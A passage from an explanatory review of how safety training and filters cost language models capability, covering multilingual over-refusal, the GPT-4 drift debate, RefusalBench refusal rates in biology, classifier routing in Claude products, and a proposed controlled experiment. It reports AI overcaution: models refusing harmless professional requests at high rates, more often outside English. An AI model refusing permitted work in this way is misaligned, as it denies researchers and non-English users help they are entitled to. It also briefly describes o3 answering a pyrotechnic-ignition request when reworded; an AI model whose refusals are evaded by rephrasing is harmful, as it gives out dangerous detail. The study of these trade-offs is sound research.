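The team used harmless prompts that looked sensitive, because ordinary questions seldom trigger a model's safeguards. It drew 100 from each of three collections: XSTest; OR-Bench, which covers a wider range of subjects; and OR-Bench-Hard, which contains the most borderline prompts, such as a question about homemade explosives in historical conflicts. GPT-4o translated the prompts from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

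The table gives the capability loss for the four models, averaged over the three collections and rounded. The last two columns show the typical length of the counterpart's response as a share of the original's.

| Model | Cost in English | Cost in other languages | Relative length in English | Relative length in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 37 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28 | 39 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
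| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 51 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57 | 47 | 1.26 | 1.19 |

In Gemma and Qwen2.5, safety training reduces capability more for non-English users than for English users. Yoon and colleagues conclude that this pattern is consistent, but Llama shows almost no difference on average, and Qwen3 shows the opposite.

### What a cost below 50 means

The definition does not specify how ties are counted, but the paper also gives the original's win rate as one minus the cost, which works only if each tie counts as half a win for both models. A cost of 50 therefore means that the two models were equally helpful, and anything lower means that the judge favoured the original. If ties counted as zero, a cost of 40 could instead mean that the counterpart won 40% of the comparisons, the original won 30% and the rest were ties, which would be a real loss from safety training.

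On this reading, only Qwen3 in English has an average cost clearly above 50. Gemma's cost of 18 means the judge strongly preferred the safety-trained original, even on prompts chosen to make it refuse. For Gemma and Qwen2.5, the higher "cost" outside English is a smaller advantage for the original. The original did lose on some sets of prompts, including OR-Bench-Hard, where Gemma's cost was 54 in Vietnamese and 53 in Arabic, but these are exceptions.

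The original might win because removing refusals also damages the counterpart. On P-MMEval, a set of ordinary tests in several languages, Gemma's counterpart averaged 62.2 and the original 66.0. But Qwen3's counterpart trailed its original by a similar amount and still won more often than it lost in English. Response length fits the results better. In English, the four models rank in the same order by capability loss from safety training as by the length of the counterpart's responses relative to the original's. Gemma's counterpart wrote answers almost 30% shorter than the original's.

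Answer length could also explain some of the difference between languages, since Gemma's counterpart wrote unusually short answers only in English. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the gap between English and the other languages shrank from 19 points to 13 for Gemma and from 11 to 8 for Qwen2.5.

Another possibility is that the two responses are harder to tell apart outside English. If both are mediocre, the judge's choices become more random and the cost moves towards 50. This would raise the cost for models that start below 50 in English and lower it for those that start above, which is roughly what the table shows. The judge doesn't seem to be worse in other languages. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese each rated about 100 pairs and agreed with it 77 to 78% of the time in each language. But the responses could still be closer in quality outside English.

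The best evidence that the gap is related to safety comes from a test with 300 ordinary instructions. On these, the gap fell to 6 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5, so it depends largely on the sensitive subject matter. The paper gives only the differences from English for this test. The differences between each model and its counterpart would be more useful, because they would show how much of Gemma's large advantage is unrelated to sensitive requests.

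### Two models trained from the same base

Comparing models without editing either one avoids these problems. Yoon and colleagues trained two models from Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 instructions. The models differed only in another 20,000 training examples, which were about safety for one and ordinary for the other. The team tested both on XSTest, OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject, another collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. They left out Korean because the small models often wrote broken Korean.

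| Language | Cost, trained pair (8B) | Cost, released Qwen3 32B and counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 41.5 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 43.8 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 41.4 | 44.1 |
| Thai | 39.5 | 45.0 |
| Average outside English | 41.6 | 47.9 |

With 300 prompts per language, the standard error for one language is at most about 3 points, so the English loss is probably not just due to chance in the choice of prompts. However, each model comes from a single training run.

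Safety training made the answers less helpful in English and more helpful in every other language tested, the reverse of the paper's general finding. The authors attribute this to the Qwen3 family, whose safeguards they think often fail to engage outside English. They present the experiment as a check on their method, arguing that if removing refusals created false losses in helpfulness, there would be no reason for the two columns to agree.

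The columns all show the largest capability loss in English, but this is a weak check because it covers only one model family and the figures for Chinese differ by 14 points. Yoon and colleagues attribute this difference to the released model's especially heavy safety training in Chinese. The experiment also cannot confirm that Gemma and Qwen2.5 lose more capability for non-English users, because it used neither family.

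Some outside evidence supports the idea that safeguards engage less in other languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in languages with little training data connect only weakly to the internal patterns associated with safety in English, although this evidence is correlational. Qwen3's results fit the idea less well. The released model gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of harmful requests in English and an average of 7.0% in the other five languages. Korean had the highest rate, 10.2%, but the difference between 32 unsafe answers out of 315 in Korean and 21 in English could be chance. The released model's safeguards against plainly harmful requests therefore worked about as well in most of these languages as in English.

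The reversal may also depend on whether Qwen3 reasons before it answers. The costs above are for the model without step-by-step reasoning. The paper's full table appears to use the version with reasoning, where the costs average about 41 in English and 40 in other languages.

The safety examples were all in English and replaced ordinary examples in six languages, which also complicates the comparison. The safety-trained model was trained on about 30,000 English examples, compared with 13,300 for the other model, and on fewer examples in every other language. Yet it did worse in English and better in the other languages, the opposite of what the amount of training data in each language would predict. The imbalance may therefore have hidden an even larger effect of safety training in English.

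The language of the safety data could also matter because a model that learns to refuse from English examples may over-refuse mainly in English. Safety data in Thai might produce a similar cost in Thai. This would explain a cost near 50 outside English, but not one near 42. For the cost to be that low, something in the safety mixture must have improved the answers, perhaps because the safety examples had fuller or better-written responses. They came from published English collections that also deal with over-refusal, while the ordinary examples came partly from volunteers and partly from templates and translations. The model could have learned a better style of answering from the safety examples and used it in all languages. Researchers could test this by training a third model on 20,000 ordinary English examples in the same style as the safety data.

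### Weak skills, refusals and thin answers

Someone who gets a poor answer in Thai can't tell whether the model is bad at Thai, refusing unnecessarily, or leaving things out. The first problem may have nothing to do with safety training, and a developer would fix each of the three differently.

Weak language skills are the easiest to identify because they affect both models in a pair. On P-MMEval, Llama 3.3 scored 77.8 in English and 67.6 in Thai, while its counterpart scored 77.1 and 66.4. The gaps are similar, at 10.2 and 10.7 points, so refusals don't explain them, and comparing the two models within Thai mostly cancels out the language weakness. That comparison would also cancel out any general damage from safety training to the model's Thai, so only the trained pair could reveal such damage.

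The refusal counts show Gemma's over-refusal directly. The table compares its refusals on two of the collections with the capability it lost to safety training. Its counterpart without safety training refused none of these prompts.

| Language | OR-Bench-Hard: refused | OR-Bench-Hard: cost | OR-Bench: refused | OR-Bench: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22% | 24.0 | 1% | 7.5 |
| Chinese | 37% | 42.5 | 5% | 25.0 |
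| Vietnamese | 53% | 54.0 | 8% | 25.7 |
| Arabic | 46% | 53.0 | 8% | 24.3 |
| Korean | 33% | 41.5 | 6% | 33.0 |
| Thai | 41% | 49.0 | 7% | 28.2 |

Refusals explain almost all of the gap on the hard prompts. If each refusal counted as a full win for the counterpart, refusals would account for 22 of the 24 points in English and 53 of the 54 in Vietnamese. Gemma refused these harmless questions more than twice as often in Vietnamese as in English. This difference in refusal rates is the study's firmest result on unequal treatment, because it does not depend on how the judge weighs two answers. Qwen2.5 shows the same pattern, refusing 12% of the hard prompts in English and 16 to 26% in the other languages.

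By contrast, Gemma refused few of the ordinary OR-Bench prompts in any language, yet its capability loss on them was 17 to 26 points larger outside English. Most of that gap must come from prompts the model answered. Yoon and colleagues think safety training makes such answers less detailed and their facts less precise, and they regard this as part of the loss that refusal counts don't measure.

One of their examples is a request for steps to check that security cameras work. The safety-trained Qwen2.5 gave ten steps. Its counterpart without safety training gave fourteen, adding checks on the camera's movement and any connected alarms, and advice to record the results. Neither response contained a mistake, and the judge slightly preferred the longer one. The missing steps are harmless, and a user would lose a little without them.

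To find out how common this is, the team had GPT-4.1 label the judge's reasons in cases where both models had answered. The most frequent reasons were how useful and complete the preferred response was. But the labels apply to whichever response won, and for Gemma and Qwen2.5 that was usually the safety-trained one. Many of the labels must therefore describe cases in which the original gave more information. The judge was also told to look for missing information, so it is unsurprising that completeness came up often. Counting the labels separately for each model's wins would show whether safety training tends to remove detail.

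It is still plausible that safety training makes some answers thin, which neither refusal counts nor multiple-choice tests would detect, but the evidence that this is widespread is weak. Even in Korean, where safety training worsened Gemma's OR-Bench results most, the judge favoured the safety-trained model by about two to one.

### Other multilingual comparisons

Other recent studies add multilingual safety to a finished assistant and compare the result with the original assistant, so they don't measure any capability lost to its earlier safety training.

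In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a model's English safeguards to train the same model in other languages. One copy receives a harmful request in both English and another language, such as Bengali, then reasons about it in English and answers in Bengali. A second copy receives only the Bengali request and is trained to match the first. The training needs no responses written by people or other models, which should limit drift, and the team reports that the models kept their general abilities.

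Safety training with ordinary SFT can make a model safer in some languages and less safe in others. In one experiment, Qwen3 8B was trained on safety data in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 13.3% to 5.7% in Korean and from 9.5% to 2.5% in Thai, although neither language was in the training data. In Javanese, it rose from 19.7% to 35.9%. Comparing capability loss at equal safety therefore requires checking the safety gain in each language.

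*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) changes a small part of a model's weights without training it. Scores on multilingual versions of MMLU and a school arithmetic test mostly stayed close to those of the unmodified models. The paper measures overall ability as an average across languages, which could hide a serious loss in one of them. With ten languages, for example, a 10-point fall in Bengali alone would lower the average by only 1 point.

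Zhang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on o1-mini's multilingual responses, which lowered arithmetic scores in all three. They measured arithmetic only with GSM8K, which is in English, so the effect in the other languages is unknown. When they repeated the training with different random seeds, Llama's small rise in unsafe answers was consistent with chance, but the model gave fewer safe responses and more "invalid" ones, which were incoherent or irrelevant.

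How researchers count incoherent responses can greatly change how safe a model appears in a given language. Qin and colleagues report that harmful requests in Swahili succeeded 95% of the time with the original Qwen3 8B. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested the same model on the same collection of harmful requests and found unsafe answers in only 8% of cases across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese combined. The two teams may have used different settings, but the results may also differ because Zhang, Liu and colleagues counted incoherent responses separately. If so, many of the apparent failures of Qwen3's safeguards in Swahili could be incoherent answers caused by the model's poor Swahili.

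## Refusals and apparent decline in deployed systems

Most people use language models as online services, where nobody outside the company can rerun the training without the safety data. Users see a request, a response and perhaps a version name. The company can change the model's weights, the system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation) or the filters that check requests and responses, and these changes can look the same from outside. The Stanford researcher James Zou, who measured such changes in 2023, called the models black boxes. In remarks carried by Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Getting Worse?* (2023), he said outsiders don't know how the model, its architecture or its training data have changed.

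### Did GPT-4 get worse?

By the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had declined since its release in March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. It compared the March and June versions, both of which OpenAI still offered to developers. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* opened with the paper's most striking result, that GPT-4 had recognised 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March but only 2.4% in June.

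Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. They tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version labeled almost all of them prime, and the June version labeled almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing and only the guess had changed. In its written working, the March version would list the primes it needed to divide by, then give an answer without doing the divisions.

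Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers. On the full set of 1,000, GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, but they had drawn the composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called only numbers with those endings composite would score about 84%, the same as the March version. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out all these easy composites, which may be why the same model did well on one test and badly on the other.

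The March version did get something from its written working, because it scored only 59.6% when asked for a bare answer. The June version skipped the working even when the prompt asked for it. Its average response shrank from 638 characters to 4. Chen and colleagues found the same thing in a second test, counting the "happy" numbers in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits leads to 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1.)

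| Test | Working requested: March | Working requested: June | Bare answer: March | Bare answer: June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Counting happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 27.0% | 32.0% |

On happy numbers, the June version scored 48 points lower than the earlier version when both were prompted to show their working, but slightly higher when both were prompted for only the answer. Most of the drop therefore came from the June version not showing its working. Testing whether it could still do the calculations would have required getting it to write them out.

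The programming result has a similar explanation. Chen and colleagues sent GPT-4's solutions to 50 easy problems unedited to an automatic judge, which accepted 52% in March and 10% in June. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test penalised the model for trying to be helpful. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version still solved 52%. The gain of nine problems could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a loss. The marks were still a fault for developers, because the prompt had asked for code only and software that relied on that would have broken.

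### Why safety looked guilty

GPT-4 also became more cautious between March and June. It directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, and the share of opinion-survey questions it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer. A reader could easily conclude that this layer had made GPT-4 worse at mathematics.

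GPT-3.5, the older model in the study, fits that idea on one task but not on another. It became slightly less cautious, answering 8% of the sensitive questions instead of 2%, and its accuracy on primes rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. But on questions that required searching Wikipedia and combining several facts, its score fell by almost 9 points, while GPT-4, which had become more cautious, improved from 1.2% to 37.8%. GPT-4's gain was partly due to formatting, because its March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form the search software couldn't read.

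Chen and colleagues suggested a different common factor, that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, the March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%, mainly because it capitalised the word. Safety training could conceivably have caused this, but so could training on code or chat, or anything else OpenAI changed that spring. The study did not test a version of GPT-4 that had the other changes but not the safety training.

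Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. They argued that the data showed a change in behaviour but gave no evidence of lost capability, which seems right. Their broader claim, that chatbots acquire their capabilities before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning only brings them out or suppresses them, is too simple for today's models. Reinforcement learning made the Olmo 3 assistant better at competition mathematics, and some late safety stages seem to have caused a real loss of capability.

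OpenAI denied making GPT-4 worse on purpose. In July 2023, however, it acknowledged that performance on some tasks might have worsened while most measures improved, according to an article reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project. Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about language models, doubted that GPT-4 had declined and thought people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. He thought the lack of release notes was perhaps the more important issue. Notes on changes to the training, system prompt and filters would at least have narrowed down the possible causes.

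### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

Outside researchers can study over-refusal more easily than a lost skill because the refusal is visible in the response. To test for it, they build sets of harmless prompts that look sensitive, such as XSTest and OR-Bench, two of the collections that Yoon and colleagues used.

XSTest contains 250 handwritten prompts, in ten categories, that are harmless but could be mistaken for harmful ones. Many use a violent word in an innocent sense, as in a question about killing a computer process. XSTest also includes unsafe counterparts, so that a model cannot do well by answering everything. OR-Bench contains 80,000 automatically generated prompts. A language model writes harmful requests and rewrites them as harmless ones on the same sensitive subjects, and other models then discard any rewrites that still seem unsafe. OR-Bench covers far more subjects,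 but people can reasonably disagree about whether some of its borderline prompts deserve a full answer.

Among the 32 models tested in OR-Bench, those that blocked more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. *BioTIER* (2026), a newer biology benchmark, says this demonstrates that safety tuning causes over-refusal. The correlation fits that explanation, but the models came from eight families and differed in much besides safety tuning. OpenAI's matched models are better evidence of a cause, because human-labelled safety data increased over-refusal in them. *BioTIER* also cites FalseReject, which found that training models to reason in a structured way reduced over-refusal without making them less safe.

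### Refusals in professional work

The most detailed recent figures are for biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 requests for help with protein research. The requests come in sets of three that differ only in the target. In one set, the user wants to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents. The team also wrote 15 plainly harmful requests that any well-behaved model should refuse, and put every request to each model five times.

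| Model | Refused: harmless target | Refused: dangerous target | Refused: plainly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

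Some of these models refuse most legitimate requests in the field. Refusal rates depended on the task as well as the target. With harmless human proteins, the four Claude models together refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. In automated research, where a model runs a chain of tools, a single refusal can stop the project.

Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model tells the cases apart by subtracting its refusal rate for harmless targets from its refusal rate for dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 scores highest, at 0.79, while Opus 4.7 scores 0.23 and Gemini 0.13. But this measure counts every refusal in the middle column as correct, even though a protein that binds to a toxin might be the start of an antidote. Gemini refused 96% of the plainly harmful requests and very few of the harmless ones, which many biologists would call good judgement.

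These rates describe services rather than trained models. If a filter blocks a share $f$ of requests and the model refuses a share $m$ of those that get through, a user sees a refusal rate of

$$R = f + (1 - f)\,m$$

and cannot tell the two parts apart. The 76.6% for Opus 4.7 could come entirely from the model, entirely from a filter, or from a filter that blocks half the requests and a model that refuses 53% of the rest.

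Weidener and colleagues think filters play a large part in Anthropic's figures. Their AI judges attributed 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals to a safety policy, and the refusals of plainly harmful requests came back marked as filtered content. They also note that changing the system prompt moved the Claude models' overall refusal rates by less than 7 points, far less than for the other models tested. This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because the Claude models already refused every request about the riskier targets, so those rates could not go any higher. On harmless targets alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 42% to 62% depending on the system prompt.

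The share of harmless requests refused rose from 33.3% with Opus 4.6 to 76.6% with Opus 4.7. This rise has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic may have trained the newer model to be more cautious, or it may have put a stricter filter in front of it. Anthropic has released several models since, so these rates may be out of date.

Evidence on refusals in medicine and cybersecurity is more limited. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark of questions about controlled substances, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% and a Mistral model attempted all. The topic is close to medicine, but the model is old, and 73% is not an over-refusal rate because not every question about controlled drugs is harmless. For cybersecurity, Anthropic has published how much the number of blocked requests changed between versions, but that doesn't show how often a security tester's legitimate requests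 will fail.

### One model behind two products

Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos show how far filters alone can change a product. They are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, small AI systems that flag risky requests. When one flags a request, a less capable model answers instead of Fable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of an earlier pair of models, acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but put the average at under 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, so the rate could be much higher among biologists and security staff.

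In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules, and the number of biology requests it diverted fell by about 85%. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change was meant to let through everyday questions, such as those about symptoms and lab results. If someone had tested Fable 5 on such questions before and after, it would probably have seemed to get better at medicine, although the change was to the classifier.

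The filters loosened again with version 5.2 in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. The percentages don't show how many of the requests Fable 5.1 blocked were harmless, or how many harmless requests Fable 5.2 still blocks.

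The launch figures don't allow a direct comparison of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, but Pogorelec gives no score for Fable 5.2. In the system card for the June models, Anthropic reports some safety results for Mythos 5 "and by extension Fable 5", which makes sense for tests that the filters don't affect.

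It is possible to work out roughly what a gap would look like. If the filter diverts a share $b$ of a test's questions, and these are no harder or easier than the rest, then

$$\text{Fable's score} = (1 - b)\,s_{\text{Mythos}} + b\,s_{\text{fallback}}$$

where $s_{\text{Mythos}}$ is the score of the shared model and $s_{\text{fallback}}$ is the score of the model that answers diverted requests. On ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 scored 78% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 sent diverted requests to Opus 4.8. If its filter caught half the test, Fable 5 would score about 59%, and if it caught everything, 40%.

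None of that 38-point gap would come from safety training, because Fable and Mythos share the same weights. Any skill that safety training removed from those weights would be missing from both models, so comparing them would not reveal the loss. Users would still experience the gap as capability lost to safety, and for a security team it would be a serious loss.

Researchers with access to both Mythos and Fable could still distinguish some of the model's own refusals from those caused by filters. If Mythos declines a security question that no filter has touched, the refusal comes from the model itself. Researchers would have to check which filters remain, since Anthropic lifted the safeguards on Mythos 5 only in some areas. If the two products differed on an unrelated subject, such as history, that would suggest Fable's classifiers were flagging questions they were not meant to flag.

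### Refusing or answering safely

OpenAI has tested whether a different kind of safety training can avoid some refusals. Its paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* shows how much a trained refusal can depend on wording. The researchers asked o3, a reasoning model trained to refuse, for the current, battery and wiring needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model gave full details when the request sounded like a technical specification, but refused when a request for the same information began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

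Safe-completion training judges the response instead of the user's apparent intent. During reinforcement learning, each response to a safety-related prompt earns

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is a score for helpfulness and $s$ a score for safety, both between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little because $h$ is low. The model can do well by giving general information without the dangerous details, or by declining and suggesting a safe alternative.

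A controlled experiment compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise matched models. Human reviewers judged responses to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, and rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's more helpful 30% of the time; the rest were ties. The result suggests that much of the helpfulness lost to refusal training comes from refusing, and that developers can recover it without making the model less safe.

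The automatic grades warrant more caution. The largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious prompts. A flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a point without doing anything the user asked. The gains on harmless and ambiguous prompts were small. All the prompts concerned safety, so the experiment does not show whether either method affects performance in mathematics or coding.

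The researchers also compared two released products, o3 and GPT-5, the second of which had safe-completion training. GPT-5 was more helpful, and it was safer by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. But it also had a different architecture, different training data and greater general ability, so safe-completion training cannot account for all of the improvement.

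## An experiment that could settle the question

o3 and GPT-5 differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what safety training costs. A developer could avoid the problem by training several assistants from one base model, identical except for their safety data. Earlier studies did parts of this. Lambert and colleagues removed Tülu 3's safety data but did not rerun the later stages, and Yoon and colleagues trained a matched pair of Qwen3 models but ran each only once.

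### Six ways to train one model

The pretraining data should be public, so that researchers can check it for safety material. The recipe should also include training in long reasoning, because most reports of a safety tax involve reasoning models. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model meets both conditions.

The researchers would first divide the post-training data into general and safety examples. They would have to search the general examples for refusals, since Tülu 3 still behaved fairly safely after its developers removed the datasets labelled as safety. Then they would train six versions, or "arms".

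| Arm | Training |
|---|---|
| General | General data only |
| Control | General data with harmless control data mixed in |
| Safety | General data with all the safety data mixed in |
| Low dose | The same as Safety, but with control data in place of three-quarters of the safety examples |
| Safety last | The finished General model, then all the safety data in a final stage |
| Control last | The finished General model, then the control data in a final stage |

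Each comparison answers a different question.

| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| General and Safety | The full loss from adding safety data |
| General and Control | The loss from extra training of any kind |
| Control and Safety | The loss from what the safety examples teach |
| Control, Low dose and Safety | Whether the loss grows with the amount of safety data |
| Safety and Safety last | Whether mixing the data in does less damage than adding it at the end |
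| Control last and Safety last | The loss from the safety content of a late stage |

Comparing General with Safety measures the capability lost to safety training, as defined earlier. Shapley averaging is unnecessary because nobody would release an assistant without general training.

Every arm has to go through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning after SFT. Researchers should repeat the procedure for creating preference data in each arm instead of reusing the same data. Tülu 3's preference data, for example, includes responses written by its own SFT model. Reusing it would train the General arm on text from a model that had already learned to refuse.

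The arms will probably end up with different levels of safety. Low dose and Safety give two points on a curve of capability against safety, so researchers can estimate the capability loss at any safety level between them. For the late stage, they can get more points with little extra compute by saving checkpoints during training.

A team with a small budget should drop the late-stage arms first, then Low dose. The remaining three arms still separate the effect of safety content from the effect of extra training. If the team can run only two arms, it should choose General and Safety to decide whether to keep the safety data, or Control and Safety to decide whether to rewrite it. It should not reduce the number of training runs per arm to keep more arms, because a difference between two single runs may be due to chance.

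### Choosing the control data

Control examples should differ from safety examples in what they teach and in as little else as possible. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used closely matched controls to study how narrow harmful training can make a model misbehave more widely. For 12 of their 13 harmful datasets, they trained a second model on the same prompts with good answers, using the same settings and random seed. The second models showed almost none of the wider misbehaviour, so the prompts and fine-tuning itself were not the cause.

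Safety data doesn't allow such an exact match. If researchers kept a request for help with a bank robbery and replaced the refusal with a plan, they would train the model to comply with harmful requests. They need a harmless prompt on a related subject instead, such as how banks deter robbers, with an answer that has the same writer and length as the refusal and causes the same amount of drift.

A useful extra control for the late stage could be to train the model on its own answers to harmless questions, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* did. Even this familiar text left that paper's model slightly less safe after five passes through the data, so training itself may do a little damage.

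Researchers could apply the same idea to capability by training copies of the General model on three sets of examples:

- the model's own answers to harmless prompts
- another writer's answers to the same prompts
- that writer's refusals of harmful prompts

If the copies lost 1, 4 and 5 points in mathematics, training itself would account for 1 point, unfamiliar text for 3 and the safety content for the last 1. This control works better for the late stage than for the mixed arms, because a base model cannot yet write good answers for itself. If the developer would normally mix general examples into a late safety stage, as Sun and colleagues did in one of their comparisons, every copy should get the same general examples.

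### How many training runs

A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Lambert and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model with three seeds and got average test scores of 71.8, 70.0 and 72.6. The five runs of the 8-billion-parameter model scored between 59.8 and 60.1.

The team kept the best run at each size, so the full-mixture model in its safety ablation was the best of five runs and scored about 0.2 points above their mean. The model without safety data had only one run. The 0.2-point advantage is noticeable because the two models' ability scores differed by only 0.6 points.

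Some models' scores vary much more between seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a Qwen model to reason in Greek and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 from three seeds. That range was wider than the effect of any change they made to the data or recipe. Safety scores also vary between seeds. In the study that trained models on their own answers, one model's rate of harmful responses after ordinary fine-tuning ranged from 73% to 82%.

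If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the loss to detect, the number of runs needed in each arm is roughly

$$s = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of that size. The three 70B scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so detecting a 1-point loss would take about 28 runs per arm, and a 2-point loss about 7. Three runs give only a crude estimate of $\sigma$, which could plausibly be from 0.7 to 8 points. For the 8B model, $\sigma$ is about 0.13, so a handful of runs would be enough for the average score, though individual tests will vary more.

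Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they needed 11 runs per arm for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, and 40 for a smaller one. They didn't have the resources for either. Many researchers don't check for this variation. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites a review of 85 papers in which 24 used a single fixed seed.

Small formatting choices can affect scores as much as the seed. A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's words from the assistant's. When Lambert and colleagues tried five templates on an early version of Tülu 3, the average score ranged from 51.6 to 53.0. If the safety-trained model and the control used different templates, the templates alone could produce a gap of more than a point that looks like a safety tax. All the arms should use the same template, and repeating the main comparison with another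 would show whether the result depends on the template.

### How many questions

Even if training always produced the same model, its score would depend on which questions the test happened to include. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from all those the test could have asked. If two models each have accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, and the researcher compares only their total scores, the formula given earlier for the standard error of a difference simplifies to

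$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, this is about 4.6 points on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 12 points on the 30 questions of AIME.

For an 80% chance of detection, the true loss has to be about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of the same 1.96 and 0.84. Solving for the number of questions gives

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\Delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.42}{0.01^2} \approx 33{,}000$$

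for a loss of 1 point, or 0.01.

Comparing the models question by question needs far fewer. When both are right or both are wrong, the question shows no difference between them, so only disagreements add noise. Suppose the models disagree on 10% of questions, with the control model alone correct on 5.5% and the safety-trained model alone correct on 4.5%. The loss is still 1 point, but the variance per question falls from 0.42 to about 0.10, and the number needed falls to

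$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.10}{0.01^2} \approx 7{,}800$$

The table applies both calculations to common tests, assuming 70% accuracy and 10% disagreement throughout.

| Test | Questions | Smallest detectable loss, total scores only | Smallest detectable loss, question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 33 points | 16 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 13 points | 6.3 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 8.1 points | 4.0 points |
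| GSM8K | 1,319 | 5.0 points | 2.4 points |
| MATH (full test) | 5,000 | 2.6 points | 1.3 points |
| MMLU | About 14,000 | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |

The 10% figure may be too low. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared models with compressed copies of themselves in 1,707 cases and found a median disagreement of 12%. Models from separate training runs would probably disagree more often. At 20% disagreement, the experiment would need twice as many questions.

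Part of the disagreement comes from random variation in a model's answers, and researchers can reduce its effect by collecting several answers to each question. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

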